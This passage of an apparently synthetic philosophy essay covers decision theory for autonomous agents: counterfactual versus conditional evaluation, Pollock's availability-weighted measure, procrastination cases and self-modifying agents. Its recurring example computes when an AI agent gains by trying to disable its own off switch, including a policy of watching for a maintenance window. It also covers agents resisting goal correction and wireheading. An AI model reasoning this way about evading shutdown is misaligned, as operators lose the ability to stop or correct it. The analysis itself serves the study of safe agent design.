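In a later work, *The Mystery of Agency*, Schwarz suggests that it may be best for the agent to have no beliefs about what causes its own commands. Suppose Jack can take the bus to town for £2 or hire a limousine for £2,000. He would hire the limousine only if he were immensely rich, but nobody would advise him to hire it on the ground that he would then be rich. When we evaluate a choice, we consider its effects, not what might have led to it.

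Schwarz recommends the same for robots. A robot should have beliefs about what each command is likely to lead to, but not about where the command comes from, so that it doesn't choose a command because it would like the past that goes with that command. The robot then treats its commands as interventions from outside the causal order and assumes that all of them are available.

Schwarz admits that this way of thinking is a fiction. A robot's choices have causes, and a low battery can stop a signal from going out. The fiction also leads to puzzles. Suppose Jocasta believes that the universe follows certain deterministic laws, and she truthfully answers "yes" when asked whether it does. To evaluate the answer "no", we want to hold both the laws and the past fixed, but together they guarantee that she says "yes". If we let the laws vary, "no" might have been the true answer. Schwarz knows of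 no alternative that is both workable and correct, and he thinks we may have to accept the puzzles.

His advice amounts to counterfactual evaluation of commands. Hedden instead gives the conditional formula and says that the difference between the two methods won't matter for his argument. That is fair for his purposes, but the difference can matter a great deal to an agent that estimates its chance of success from past attempts.

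### A misleading record of success

Suppose an AI agent has a log of 100 earlier attempts to disable off switches like its own. Most of these attempts took place when the lock was faulty.

| Lock | Attempts | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 80 | 76 |
| Sound | 20 | 4 |
| All | 100 | 80 |

The overall success rate is 80%, but the lock on the agent's own switch is sound, so q is 0.2. Assume a faulty lock makes the switch easier to disable without changing the chance of shutdown while the agent works, so working is still worth 6. If the agent uses the overall rate, the attempt is worth 10 × 0.8 − 1 = 7, and it tries to disable the switch. If it holds the condition of the lock fixed, the attempt is worth 10 × 0.2 − 1 = 1, and it keeps working. Scoring the attempt instead of the act doesn't prevent the mistake when the agent uses the overall rate, because that rate understates the risk of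 failure.

Conditional evaluation may not be at fault for this. Its defenders can reply that an agent should condition on everything it knows, not only on making an attempt. If the agent knows that the lock is sound, the relevant success rate is 4 out of 20, and both methods then give 1.

The reply works when the agent knows what connects past attempts with past successes. Suppose instead that the agent can't inspect the lock. It thinks that one lock in five is faulty, and that agents like itself make an attempt on 64% of faulty locks and 4% of sound ones. These agents may be responding to a cue they don't recognise.

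- Counterfactual evaluation leaves the chance of a faulty lock at 0.2. The chance of success is 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.35, and the attempt is worth 2.5.
- Conditional evaluation treats the attempt as evidence about the lock. The chance of a faulty lock rises to 0.128 / (0.128 + 0.032) = 0.8. The chance of success is therefore 0.8, and the attempt is worth 7.

Working is worth 6, so the two methods again recommend different choices, even though both score the attempt and use all the agent's information.

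The two methods would agree if the agent knew more about itself, though not always on the lower value. If the agent notices that it is inclined to make the attempt, and this inclination is correlated with faulty locks, it has evidence of a fault before it chooses. Both methods should then use a success rate of 0.8 and choose the switch. If the agent instead knows that it will make the attempt whatever the condition of the lock, the attempt is no evidence of a fault, and both methods give 2.5. The methods still disagree only when the agent expects its choice to depend on the lock in a way it can't observe beforehand. This could happen in an AI system whose outputs respond to input details that its own estimates leave out.

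In that case, counterfactual evaluation seems safer for a designer. The 80% rate depends on agents making attempts selectively. An agent that made the attempt every time because of the figure of 7 would meet sound locks four times out of five, and its attempts would be worth 2.5 on average.

Schwarz suggests letting a robot issue commands at random early in its life and observe what they do. An agent making random attempts would encounter faulty and sound locks in their true proportions, so its success rate would be about 35%, the figure needed for counterfactual evaluation. A log of attempts that earlier agents chose to make may not reflect those proportions. But operators are unlikely to let an agent practise disabling its off switch at random, so such a log may be all the evidence it has.

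## Discounting by the chance of being able to try

Scoring the attempt accounts for failure but assumes that the agent will get to make the attempt. A log of past attempts can't correct this assumption, because it has no entries for agents that never got the chance. Pollock proposes a measure that uses both availability, p, and the success probability, q. He builds it from simpler formulas, revising each one when it gives a plainly wrong answer.

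### Building the measure

The simplest idea is to multiply the value of the act by the chance of success, which gives q × V(A). But if you try to move a boulder with a pry bar and it stays put, you have still used energy and may have pulled a muscle in your back. These harms come from trying, so multiplying them by the chance of success makes them too small. For the off switch, the formula gives 9q, while the attempt is worth 10q − 1, because the formula counts a failed attempt as 0 instead of −1. The difference is minor here, but if failure were worth −20, the attempt would beat working only if q exceeded about 0.9, while an agent that used 9q would make the attempt at any q above 0.67.

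Using the value of the attempt, V(try A), fixes this but leaves out availability. In a war game, you might plan to attack with an airplane that your opponent could destroy first. If the airplane is gone, you can't even try to attack with it, and this risk should count when you compare the plan with other ways of attacking. So we might multiply by availability as well:

P(can try A) × V(try A)

Pollock shows that this fails too. Suppose you get $10 whatever you do. Option A would add $10, but you have only a 50% chance of being able to try it. Option B would add $1, and you can certainly try it. Both are sure to succeed if you try them. You should choose A, since a 50% chance of an extra $10 is better than a certain extra $1. But trying A leaves you with $20 in total and trying B leaves you with $11, so the formula gives 0.5 × 20 = 10 for A and 11 for B.

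The formula goes wrong because it halves the $10 that you get anyway, as if you would lose it if you couldn't try A. With ordinary expected values, adding $10 to every outcome adds $10 to every option, so the ranking stays the same. But once we multiply by availability, an option with p = 0.5 gains only $5, while one with p = 1 gains $10. We therefore have to subtract what you would get anyway before multiplying. Pollock's baseline is *nil*, which means taking none of the alternatives. Nil is worth $10 here, so A scores 0.5 × (20 − 10) = 5 and B scores 1 × (11 − 10) = 1.

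One more case requires a final change. You have no money, but you have a one-in-a-million chance of winning a lottery whose prize is a single $20 bill. Rotating a $20 bill in your hand through a full turn gains and loses you nothing. You can try this only if you have won, so the attempt is worth $20, while nil is worth almost nothing. Subtracting the value of nil from the value of the attempt credits the rotation with nearly the whole prize. The final score is tiny because you are so unlikely to win, but if your chance of winning were 50%, the rotation would score 0.5 × (20 − 10) = 5, as much as option A above.

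The mistake resembles the one with "I raise my arms". Supposing that you try brings in the good news that you are able to try. To remove it, we compare trying with doing nothing *in the situation where you could have tried*. You have the $20 there in either case, so the difference is 0. Pollock's measure is therefore

P(can try A) × [V(try A) − V(nil | can try A)]

If the agent has no chance of being able to try, the value of trying is undefined, and Pollock sets the score to 0. He calls this score "expected utility" to distinguish it from the act's ordinary expected value.

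### Availability as evidence

With conditional evaluation, V(try A) already takes into account that the agent is able to try, because anyone who tries must be able to. Counterfactual evaluation needs an extra step to account for this. *The Logical Foundations of Decision-Theoretic Planning in Autonomous Agents* (Pollock, 2003) illustrates the step with the war game. If your airplane is still intact when the time comes, that is some evidence that earlier attacks crippled the enemy's air force, which would make your own attack more likely to succeed.

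Suppose there is a 0.5 chance that earlier attacks crippled the enemy. Your airplane has a 0.9 chance of surviving if they did and a 0.3 chance if they didn't, so its overall chance of surviving is 0.6. Your attack would have a 0.8 chance of success against a crippled enemy and a 0.2 chance otherwise. Counterfactual evaluation holds the state of the enemy fixed, so under it the attack has a 0.5 chance of success. But if the airplane has survived, the chance that the enemy is crippled is 0.45 / 0.6 = 0.75, and the attack has a 0.65 chance of success.

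Pollock argues for using 0.65, so he replaces V(try A) with V(try A | can try A). This mixes the two methods, because the agent treats being able to try as evidence but not its choice to try. The mixture makes sense because you will attack only if the airplane survives, so you should judge the attack by its prospects in those cases. In *Causal probability*, according to a review of Pollock's paper, he averages over the background situations in which an agent might act, and he defines both conditional and unconditional averages.

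An AI agent could learn about q in the same way. If it finds that an account with access to its off switch is still open, the operators may be less careful than it thought, and the lock on the switch may be weaker too.

### The policy behind the formula

Pollock concedes that his formula looks ad hoc. To justify it, he shows that it ranks acts in the same order as ordinary expected value ranks certain *conditional policies*. A conditional policy of the simplest kind tells the agent to do A if some condition C holds and otherwise to do nothing. Its value is

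P(C) × V(A | C) + P(not C) × V(nil | not C)

An agent that does nothing in either case gets

P(C) × V(nil | C) + P(not C) × V(nil | not C)

Now subtract the second line from the first. The parts in which C is false cancel, which leaves

P(C) × [V(A | C) − V(nil | C)]

Replacing A with "try A" and C with "the agent can try A" gives Pollock's measure. An act's score is therefore the value of the policy "try A if you can, otherwise do nothing" minus the value of doing nothing. We subtract the same amount for every act, so ranking acts by score gives the same order as ranking them by policy value. In the dollar case, the policy for A is worth 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 10 = 15 and the policy for B is worth 11. Doing nothing is worth 10, so the scores are 5 and 1.

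The proof treats "do nothing whether or not C holds" as the same as doing nothing. This is harmless under counterfactual evaluation because C is settled before the agent acts. It could be a problem under conditional evaluation if agents tend to be idle when they lack access. Doing nothing would then be evidence about C, so the amount subtracted could differ from one act to another, and the rankings might no longer match.

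People mostly choose between ordinary acts, which is a problem for theories that score only attempts. The equivalence helps with this problem. Pollock argues that the most you can be sure of doing is trying if you are able to. Choosing to go to the cinema therefore amounts to adopting the policy of trying to go if you can, and the value of that policy determines whether you should choose the act. The measure leaves out the chance that you could try but never get around to it, which Pollock thinks has no bearing on whether you ought to go.

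### When low availability deters

In the off-switch example with q = 0.8, attempting to disable the switch is worth 7 and working is worth 6. Suppose that doing neither is worth 0, and that the agent can reach the switch only if its operators open a maintenance window, which has probability p. Pollock's measure gives 7p for disabling the switch and 6 for working, which the agent can certainly do. Disabling the switch scores higher only if p is above 6/7, or about 0.86. If p is 0.5, disabling scores 3.5, so the agent should work.

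This calculation assumes that the agent does nothing if the window stays closed. But suppose it can find out for free whether the window is open, and can get on with its task if it isn't. The policy "try to disable the switch if you can, otherwise work" is then worth

7p + 6(1 − p) = 6 + p

For any positive p, this is better than working. Even if the window has only a 1% chance of opening, the policy is worth 6.01.

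Whether the agent should plan on the switch depends on what it can do if it finds itself unable to try. If that fallback has value f, planning on the switch is better than working when 7p + f(1 − p) > 6, that is, when p > (6 − f) / (7 − f).

| What the agent gets if it can't try (f) | Availability above which it should plan on the switch |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.86 |
| 3 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 0 |

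An agent that has to stop working while it waits for the window may miss its deadline, which would put it in the top row, while an agent that can keep working is in the bottom row. Low availability deters an agent only when it could lose the chance to do something else.

With a free fallback, availability doesn't affect which policy is better. If v is the value of the attempt, attempting when the window is open and working otherwise is worth p(v − 6) more than always working, so it is better whenever v is above 6. With q = 0.2, the attempt is worth 1 and the policy is worth 6 − 5p, which is less than working for any positive p. Operators can reduce how often the agent disables its switch by rarely opening the window. With p = 0.01 and q = 0.8, it succeeds in fewer than one in a hundred tasks. But the agent still has a reason to look for an opening. A lock that lowers q below 0.7 removes that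 reason, because working is then better even when the window is open.

Pollock's formula doesn't cover the free fallback, because it evaluates only policies that end in doing nothing. In a footnote, he mentions a more general kind, "Do A if P and do B if ~P", where ~P means that P is false. The fallback policy has this form, with the attempt as A and working as B. Pollock needs only the simpler kind to explain his measure, but in everyday life people usually have something else they could do. For the cinema trip, trying was worth 5, against 6 for staying home with the book. If you can find out from the radio before you leave whether the buses are running, you can plan to go if they are and read if they aren't. You then have an even chance of the film, worth 10, or the book, worth 6, so the plan is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 6 = 8. The chance of a strike is the same, but finding out in advance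 turns a risk of failing into a risk of being unable to try, which lowers the plan's value much less.

Pollock's *Some Logical Conundrums for Decision-Theoretic Contingency Planning* discusses plans of this kind as a problem for AI. Some planning programs added a fallback only when they could not find a way to secure a condition that the original plan needed. Pollock argues that a planner should be able to add a condition to a plan whenever doing so raises the plan's expected value.

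He also points out that finding out takes planning and can interfere with the rest of the plan. If you buy a television to watch the weather forecast, you may have no money left for the lunch you were planning, so a newspaper might be better. In the off-switch example, if checking the window reduces the payoff by k, the fallback policy is worth 6 + p − k, which beats working only if p is greater than k.

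The agent may also be wrong about whether the condition holds. Pollock therefore wants a planner to work out what will happen if the agent *believes* that the condition holds. Suppose our agent mistakes a closed window for an open one 5% of the time and then makes a failed attempt worth −1. Each such mistake costs it 7 compared with working, so the policy is worth

6 + p − 0.35(1 − p)

This is greater than 6 only if p is above about 0.26. Rare access can therefore deter an agent that can't reliably tell when it has access, because it will usually be wrong when it thinks it does.

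### From acts to plans

So far the agent has compared single acts, but Pollock argues that an autonomous agent often has to choose among plans instead. For example, a robot may have to move a ton of gold and a ton of silver with a one-ton truck. Of the single acts, taking both loads at once may score highest, even though it could damage the springs. But if there is time, two trips may be better. An agent that compares acts one at a time never considers the two trips together, and neither trip alone would score highest.

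Pollock extends his measure to plans by asking what it means to try to carry one out. Suppose you set out to make tea, heat the water, and then find that there are no tea bags. You tried to make tea, although you never got to try most of the steps. For a simple sequence of steps, Pollock concludes that trying to carry out the plan means trying the first step and then trying each later step if you can. An agent can therefore try the whole plan if it can try the first step, though the risk that a later step will be unavailable lowers the plan's value.

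If the background conditions are independent of what the agent does, the score of such a plan is the sum of its steps' contributions. Each step contributes what it would add if the agent got to try it, multiplied by the chance that the agent will get that far. Suppose our agent can always request access to the switch, and that the request adds −1 compared with doing nothing. The request works half the time, and access lets the agent make the attempt worth 7, so the attempt contributes 0.5 × 7 = 3.5 and the plan scores 2.5. The request alone scores −1, so the agent has a reason to make it only as part of the plan.

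Pollock argues in *Against Optimality* that, outside simple, closed problems, there is usually no highest-scoring plan for an agent to adopt. Suppose an office robot must deliver a document to one of two offices, and the first is easier to reach. Delivering to the second office and then recharging the battery may score higher than delivering to the first alone. But delivering to the first and then recharging scores higher still, and the robot can keep extending its plans in this way by adding unrelated goals.

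A plan for everything the agent will ever do couldn't be extended, but no real agent could construct one. Even an agent that distinguished situations by only 300 yes-or-no features would have to plan for 2^300 situations (about 10^90), which is more than the estimated number of elementary particles in the universe.

Pollock proposes that the agent combine all the plans it has adopted but not yet carried out into a *master plan*. The agent should change the master plan if the change raises the plan's expected value. It never has to find the best plan, but it should replace a good plan when it finds a better one. Pollock calls this approach *locally global planning*.

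An agent that plans in this way gets the fallback automatically. Suppose its master plan is to work on the task, which is worth 6. Adding "but try the switch if the window opens" makes the plan worth 6 + p, so the agent should add it however small p is.

Defenders of optimal planning can reply that many problems have clear limits. Pollock accepts that a mail-delivery robot might do well by looking for the best plan. An agent with one task, one switch and a fixed deadline may be similar, and if so it can compare the policies above. Pollock answers that the best plan for a larger problem may not contain the best plan for the smaller one, so the agent can't rely on its solution to the small problem once it faces the wider world.

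Pollock says that his own theory is also incomplete. It requires the agent to consider changes to its master plan, but he only sketches how the agent should find changes worth considering. In his sketch, the agent assumes that the values of two plans add up unless it detects that they interfere. For the off switch, this would give 7 + 6 = 13 for trying the switch and working, although the finished task is worth only 10. The agent has to notice that both plans get their value from finishing the same task. Pollock expects that programs can search for such interference, but he leaves open whether they can do it efficiently.

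Hitchcock, in *Pollock on Practical Reasoning*, prefers Pollock's general model of practical reasoning to older models based on beliefs, desires and intentions, but he finds it incomplete, calling it solipsistic, egoistic and unsocial. Treating p as a fixed number is open to a similar complaint when other people control access to the switch. Suppose the operators notice that the agent keeps checking for an open window, and this raises the chance that they shut it down while it works from 0.4 to 0.5. Working under the fallback policy is then worth 5 instead of 6, so the policy as a whole is worth 7p + 5(1 − p) = 5 + 2p. An agent that never checks still gets 6 from working, so checking is better only if p is above 0.5.

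## Later choices and self-modification

A plan with several steps can fail because the agent that made it was wrong about what it would choose at later steps. Philosophers usually discuss this problem with the case of Professor Procrastinate, which Holly Smith introduced in 1978 and Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter made famous in 1986.

In Jackson and Pargetter's version, the professor is invited to review a book. The best outcome, worth 10, is that he accepts and writes the review. If he declines, someone less suitable will write it, which is worth 5. If he accepts and never writes it, nobody gets a review in time, which is worth 0. He is able to write the review, but he would probably keep putting it off. Should he accept?

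### What he could do and what he would do

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) describes two answers. According to *possibilism*, an agent ought to perform an act if it belongs to the best series of acts the agent can perform over its life. The professor can accept and then write the review, so he ought to accept. According to *actualism*, he should compare what would happen after each choice. If he wouldn't write the review, accepting leads to an outcome worth 0 and declining leads to one worth 5, so he ought to decline.

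Most of this literature assumes there is a definite fact about what the professor would do. Suppose instead that he has a 0.3 chance of following through. Accepting is then worth 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 0 = 3, which is still less than 5. He should accept only if the chance is above 0.5. An agent may fail at a later step because of weak character, or because it lacks the knowledge or skill when the time comes.

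Possibilism has a logical advantage over actualism. If the professor ought to accept and write the review, it seems to follow that he ought to accept. Under actualism this doesn't follow, because accepting and writing would turn out better than declining, but accepting would turn out worse, since he wouldn't write the review. He then seems to have a duty to decline and a duty to accept and write, and he can't fulfil both.

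*Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009), a blog post, quotes Jackson and Pargetter's answer. If the professor accepted and wrote the review, the claim that he wouldn't write it would be false, so he would have had no duty to decline and would have done everything he ought to do. The post points out that this answer fails when whether he would write the review is a matter of chance. If he was very unlikely to write it, that remains true even if he does write it, and he still had a reason to decline.

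The post's own solution is to deny that anyone has a duty to perform a sequence of acts. The professor decides now whether to accept the review and later whether to write it. Smith came to a similar view by distinguishing two kinds of ability. In one sense, the professor can accept and write the review because each step will be open to him when he reaches it. In the other, he can do it only if wanting to do it now would lead him to do it later. Smith argued that it is pointless to tell people to do what they can do only in the first sense, since they can't use the advice. This is plausible for software agents too, because an agent can issue the first command of a plan now but can't yet issue the others.

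Possibilism also has trouble when the stakes are high. Suppose that someone would die if the professor accepted and then didn't write the review. Possibilism still implies that he ought to accept, although accepting would probably be disastrous. Possibilists reply that accepting is his *unconditional* obligation, and that he has a *conditional* obligation to decline, given that he won't write the review.

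They say something similar about a friend who knows the professor well and clearly should advise him to decline. Fred Feldman compares the friend to someone with a child who always does the opposite of what he is told. If hundreds of lives depend on the child turning right, you shouldn't tell him to turn right, even though that is what he ought to do.

These replies may rescue possibilism as a theory of what to blame the professor for. But even on these replies, declining is better given his likely behaviour, which is what an agent needs to know when choosing its next action. Christopher Woodard's example of a nervous flyer makes the same point without involving moral duties. If she bought a plane ticket, she would not board the plane. It is hard to believe that this is irrelevant to whether she should buy the ticket.

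An agent choosing what to do should therefore not value acceptance at 10, because that value, like the 9 for disabling the off switch, leaves out the chance of failure.

Actualism has a problem too, because it seems to excuse people too easily. The less reliable the professor is, the less he has to take on. In practice, a learning agent that declines every long project because it expects not to finish also gets no evidence about whether it has become more reliable.

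Jackson and Pargetter separate the question of how to evaluate options from the question of which options to compare. Suppose someone is about to do something awful and would otherwise do something even worse, though a good alternative is available. To decide whether the person ought to do the awful thing, Jackson and Pargetter compare it only with what the person would do instead. Ralph Wedgwood also compares it with the good alternative. *The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2009) dismisses this disagreement about which options to compare as merely semantic. The disagreement makes no difference to an agent that scores everything it could do now.

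### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choice

The professor may put off the review because his preferences change as the work gets closer. Psychologists have found that people and other animals often prefer a larger, later reward to a smaller, earlier one when both are far away, but switch to the smaller one when it is close. *Hyperbolic discounting* is a standard model of this pattern. In a simple version, a reward of size R that is D days away has a present value of R / (1 + D).

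Suppose you can have a reward of 5 on day 10 or a reward of 8 on day 12. Today the first is worth 5/11, or about 0.45, and the second is worth 8/13, or about 0.62, so you plan to wait for the second. On day 10, the first is worth 5 and the second is worth 8/3, or about 2.7, so you take the first.

An agent's plans depend on both its discounting formula and what it expects itself to do later. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) distinguishes two kinds of agent. A *naive* agent assumes that its future self will value the options as it does now. A *sophisticated* agent predicts its own later decisions accurately. It can do this by *backward induction*, working out its last choice first and then reasoning back to the present. *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems* (2015) explains that this leaves only the plans that the agent will actually carry out.

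A *resolute* agent makes a plan and sticks to it even if its preferences change. The three styles give the professor different results:

| Style | How the professor reasons | What he gets on average |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | Expects to write the review, so compares 10 with 5 and accepts | 3 |
| Sophisticated | Expects a 0.3 chance of writing it, so compares 3 with 5 and declines | 5 |
| Resolute | Accepts, then writes the review because that was the plan | 10 |

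Being resolute is best here if the professor can manage it. The philosopher Edward McClennen described resolute choice as a cooperative arrangement between a person's present and future selves. *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* (2013) questions whether people are psychologically capable of it, and describes sophisticated choice as the solution for selves that don't cooperate. A professor with a 0.3 chance of following through is not resolute, and he can't make himself resolute by giving acceptance a value of 10.

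McClennen and David Gauthier go further and argue that rationality can require resoluteness. On their view, you should follow whichever way of deliberating serves you best overall, even when it leads to an action that isn't best for you at that moment. In Kavka's toxin puzzle, an agent that keeps its plans can form the intention to drink the toxin, so it gets the money. McClennen and Gauthier conclude that it should then drink. Many philosophers find this absurd, since by that point drinking only makes the agent ill.

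The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) discusses a case from Warren Quinn in which resoluteness looks better. A man wears a device with settings from 0 to 1,000 that runs an electric current through his body. Each week he can receive $10,000 for moving up one setting, but he can never permanently go back down. He can't feel the difference between neighbouring settings, so moving up always seems worth it. But the highest settings are excruciating, so if he decides week by week, he ends up in agony.

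Bratman answers that the man should choose a stopping point and keep to it, because he would later regret having gone past it. Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman doubt that he needs a plan. If you take a break from writing a memo to surf the web, one more second never determines whether you finish the memo, but you have to stop at some point. It doesn't matter whether you stop at a time you chose in advance, as long as you finish.

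In *Naïve, Resolute or Sophisticated?*, Hey and Lotito (2018) ran an experiment on how people with inconsistent preferences behave. Most subjects were naive or resolute, slightly more of them naive, and very few were sophisticated. An agent that learned to plan by imitating people might therefore not learn to predict its own later choices.

### Changing the agent that will choose

An agent that can't rely on its later choices may be able to change them. In Homer's story, Ulysses has to sail past the Sirens, whose singing would make him stay on their island. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* presents this as a choice between sailing freely, with another decision to make once he hears them, and having himself tied to the mast, which is somewhat humiliating but gets him home. The ropes don't change his desires, but they reduce the availability of staying to 0.

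An agent can instead change how it will choose. Suppose the professor can take a course that raises his chance of writing the review from 0.3 to 0.9, and that the course costs 1. Taking it and then accepting is worth

0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8

This is better than declining, which is worth 5. Taking the course reduces the value by 1, so it is worth taking if it raises his chance of writing the review above 0.6. A naive professor would see no reason to take it. He already expects to write the review, so he compares 10 without the course to 9 with it.

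An agent can have good reason to make itself temporarily irrational. In an example from Derek Parfit, a robber threatens to shoot a man's children unless he opens his safe. The man thinks the robber will probably shoot them all even if he opens it, so he takes a drug that makes him irrational. He staggers around inviting the robber to go ahead. Threats no longer work on him, so the robber's best move is to leave before the police arrive.

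People can usually change how they make later choices only slowly or in far-fetched cases, but a program may be able to edit the code that determines its later choices. Whether it makes a useful edit or a harmful one depends on how it evaluates the agent it would become.

### Three ways to evaluate a successor

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) analyses self-modification with a simple model. At each step, the agent chooses an action in the world and either keeps its current policy for the next step or installs another. In a second version, the agent chooses its next utility function, and its successor then acts on the new goals.

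Utility at each step lies between 0 and 1. The agent multiplies utility by a discount factor γ, a number below 1, for each step it has to wait, so the largest possible total is 1/(1 − γ). Ordinary learning doesn't count as self-modification here, because an agent can learn from experience while following one fixed policy that specifies how to respond to each history of actions and observations.

Let u and π be the agent's present utility function and policy, and let u′ and π′ be the ones it would have after the action. Everitt and colleagues compare three ways of calculating the action's value, where E stands for the expected value:

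- *Hedonistic:* E[u′ + γ × V(π)], with later steps judged by whatever utility function the agent has by then
- *Ignorant:* E[u + γ × V(π)], with later steps judged by u
- *Realistic:* E[u + γ × V(π′)], with later steps judged by u

V is the value of everything that follows if the policy in brackets chooses the later actions. The hedonistic agent evaluates the future by its future goals, while the other two use their present goals. The ignorant agent expects its present policy to keep choosing its actions even after it installs a different one, but the realistic agent expects the new policy to choose them.

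Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference with an agent that plays chess through a text interface and gets a reward for legal moves and for winning. A bug lets it type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always gives 1. Suppose γ is 0.9, so the largest possible total is 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10. Suppose also that, by the original utility function, proper play earns 0.6 per step and a successor that doesn't care about chess earns 0.1. The totals are then 0.6 / (1 − 0.9) = 6 for proper play and 0.1 / (1 − 0.9) = 1 for the successor.

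| Agent | Value of changing the goal | Value of keeping the goal | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 10 | 6 | Changes the goal |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | Could do either |
| Realistic | 1 | 6 | Keeps the goal |

Everitt and colleagues prove that the pattern is general. For a hedonistic agent, always installing the utility function that gives every outcome a score of 1 is an optimal policy. In the worst case, the agent then cares only about surviving to keep receiving its perfect score, and could be hard to stop. An ignorant agent gives the same value to every self-modification, so it may install a terrible policy by accident. This can happen physically, for example if a Mars rover drives into a rock and damages its computer.

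The ignorant agent resembles the naive professor because both evaluate a plan as if their present selves would carry it out, whereas the realistic agent is sophisticated.

### The theorem about realistic agents

Everitt and colleagues' main theorem is that a realistic agent makes only safe modifications. Let Q₁ be the realistic value of an action by the agent's original utility function, π₁ its first policy and π_t the policy in charge at step t. If π₁ is optimal, then for every history h that the agent actually goes through,

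Q₁(h, π_t(h)) = Q₁(h, π₁(h))

Each later policy chooses actions that are as good, by the original standard, as the ones the first policy would have chosen. The agent may still rewrite itself, for instance to compute faster, without losing anything.

The proof takes one policy at a time. Suppose the current policy acts optimally and is considering a successor that would respond badly to some observation. The agent gives every observation a positive probability, so the bad response lowers the successor's expected value. Installing that successor is therefore worse than keeping a policy that would respond well, and an optimal agent won't do it. The next policy must then also act optimally, and the same reasoning applies to the one after that.

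The argument needs several assumptions. The first policy has to be exactly optimal according to the agent's beliefs. Neither utility nor the agent's observations may depend on self-modification itself, so the environment can't react to the agent's code. The agent also has to know exactly what each modification would do. Everitt and colleagues call relaxing this last assumption an important next step.

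The result covers only situations that the agent reaches, so a later policy may be bad in situations that should never arise. The result also doesn't rule out other kinds of tampering. The chess agent won't change its goal, but it might alter the chess program to receive a high reward without winning.

Hibbard had already proved a weaker result in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2012). His agent also chooses an action and a next policy together, and it changes its policy only for a strict improvement. He showed that it never changes its policy if the discount factor is constant and the environment can't read or write the agent's program. If another policy were strictly better now, it would have to be strictly better after some observation, but the agent would already have chosen the best policy in that case.

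Everitt and colleagues point out that this result depends on how the agent breaks ties. It shows that some optimal policy never modifies itself, but ignorant agents also have such a policy, and they can still do themselves serious damage. Everitt and colleagues' own theorem covers every optimal policy of a realistic agent, so it holds however the agent breaks ties.

A modification that is safe in this sense is safe only as judged by the agent's original goals. If the designers got those goals wrong, a realistic agent will resist correction. If they want its utility function to change as it learns about human values, it may modify itself to stop learning. It may also remove any random exploration they built in, because exploring lowers its expected utility.

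### When a rewrite can go wrong

Everitt and colleagues let the agent make any modification at any time. They argue that this makes their result stronger, since an agent with fewer modifications to choose from has fewer ways to harm itself. But an agent whose modifications can fail may end up with a successor that it didn't choose.

Suppose the agent's present policy is worth 100 to it. The successor it wants to install is worth 110, and a botched version is worth 40. If the modification works with probability q, attempting it is worth

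110q + 40(1 − q) = 40 + 70q

This is more than 100 only if q is above 6/7, or about 0.86. At q = 0.8, the attempt is worth 96, so the agent should not try to modify itself. An agent that supposes "I become the improved version" values the attempt at 110 whatever q is, so it goes ahead.

The theorem rules out this case because it assumes that the present policy is optimal. No successor can then be worth more than 100, and the risk of a botched rewrite is another reason not to try. The risk becomes important when the agent falls short of the best policy, as all real agents do, and so has something to gain from a rewrite.

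The threshold depends heavily on how bad failure is. If the agent keeps a backup and can restore it after a botched rewrite, so that failure is worth 95 instead of 40, the attempt is worth making when q is above (100 − 95) / (110 − 95), or one third. But something has to notice the failure and restore the backup, and a botched successor may be unreliable for this because the rewrite may have damaged its ability to recognise failures. Rewriting in stages adds to the risk. If each of ten stages works with probability 0.9 and failures are independent, all ten work only about 35% of the time.

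### Small mistakes that grow

An agent can also choose the wrong successor, even if it installs that successor correctly. In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) use the same model as Everitt and colleagues but drop the assumption of perfect rationality. They calculate how much future value four kinds of imperfect agent could lose in the worst case.

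The last column below uses γ = 0.9 and an error ε of 0.01. With this γ, an agent could lose at most 10. In the first row, ε is how far the agent's choice may fall short of the best total value. In the next two rows, ε is an error in the agent's utility function or beliefs at each step. The last row has no ε, and in that row the correct discount factor γ\* is 0.9 but the agent uses 0.8.

| Imperfection | Largest loss | Example |
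|---|---|---|
| Doesn't always choose the best action | min(ε / γ^(t−1), 1/(1 − γ)) at step t | 0.01 at step 1, 1.9 at step 51, 10 from step 67 |
| Inaccurate utility function | 2ε / (1 − γ) | 0.2 |
| Inaccurate beliefs | 2/(1 − γ) − 2/(1 − γ(1 − ε)) | 1.7 |
| Discounts the future too heavily | About (2γ\*^k − 1) / (1 − γ\*), where γ^k = 1/2 | 4.4 |

The loss in the first row starts smallest, but it is the only one that grows. At step 1, the agent counts a loss at step 51 at only 0.9^50, or about 0.005, of its size, so losing 1.9 then is the same to it as losing 0.01 now. An agent that tolerates a mistake of 0.01 may therefore install a successor that performs well for 50 steps and badly after that. Without self-modification, such an agent stays within 0.01 of the best value throughout.

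The other three agents make the best choices by their own slightly mistaken standards, so they have no reason to install successors that would do worse by those standards. Self-modification therefore adds nothing to their losses. Setting ε to 0 in the first row recovers Everitt and colleagues' theorem.

The growth matters less to someone who really discounts later steps at the rate γ, because they lose at most 0.01. But designers often add a discount factor because planning far ahead is hard to compute, and they still care what the agent does later. A discount factor closer to 1 slows the growth. With γ = 0.99, the same mistake takes over 900 steps to reach its limit, instead of 66.

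These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim that a typical agent would do this badly. Their model also has no human operators who could correct the agent. They leave open whether an agent that knew about its own errors would be more reluctant to modify itself. The bounds do show that near-perfect rationality isn't enough for near-perfect safety in Everitt and colleagues' model.

### Vouching for a successor by proof

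An agent that wants to rewrite itself needs some way of knowing what the new version will do, and the most demanding way is to prove it. Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Gödel machine* is a design for a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, including its utility function, but only after it has proved that the rewrite increases expected utility as measured by its current utility function.

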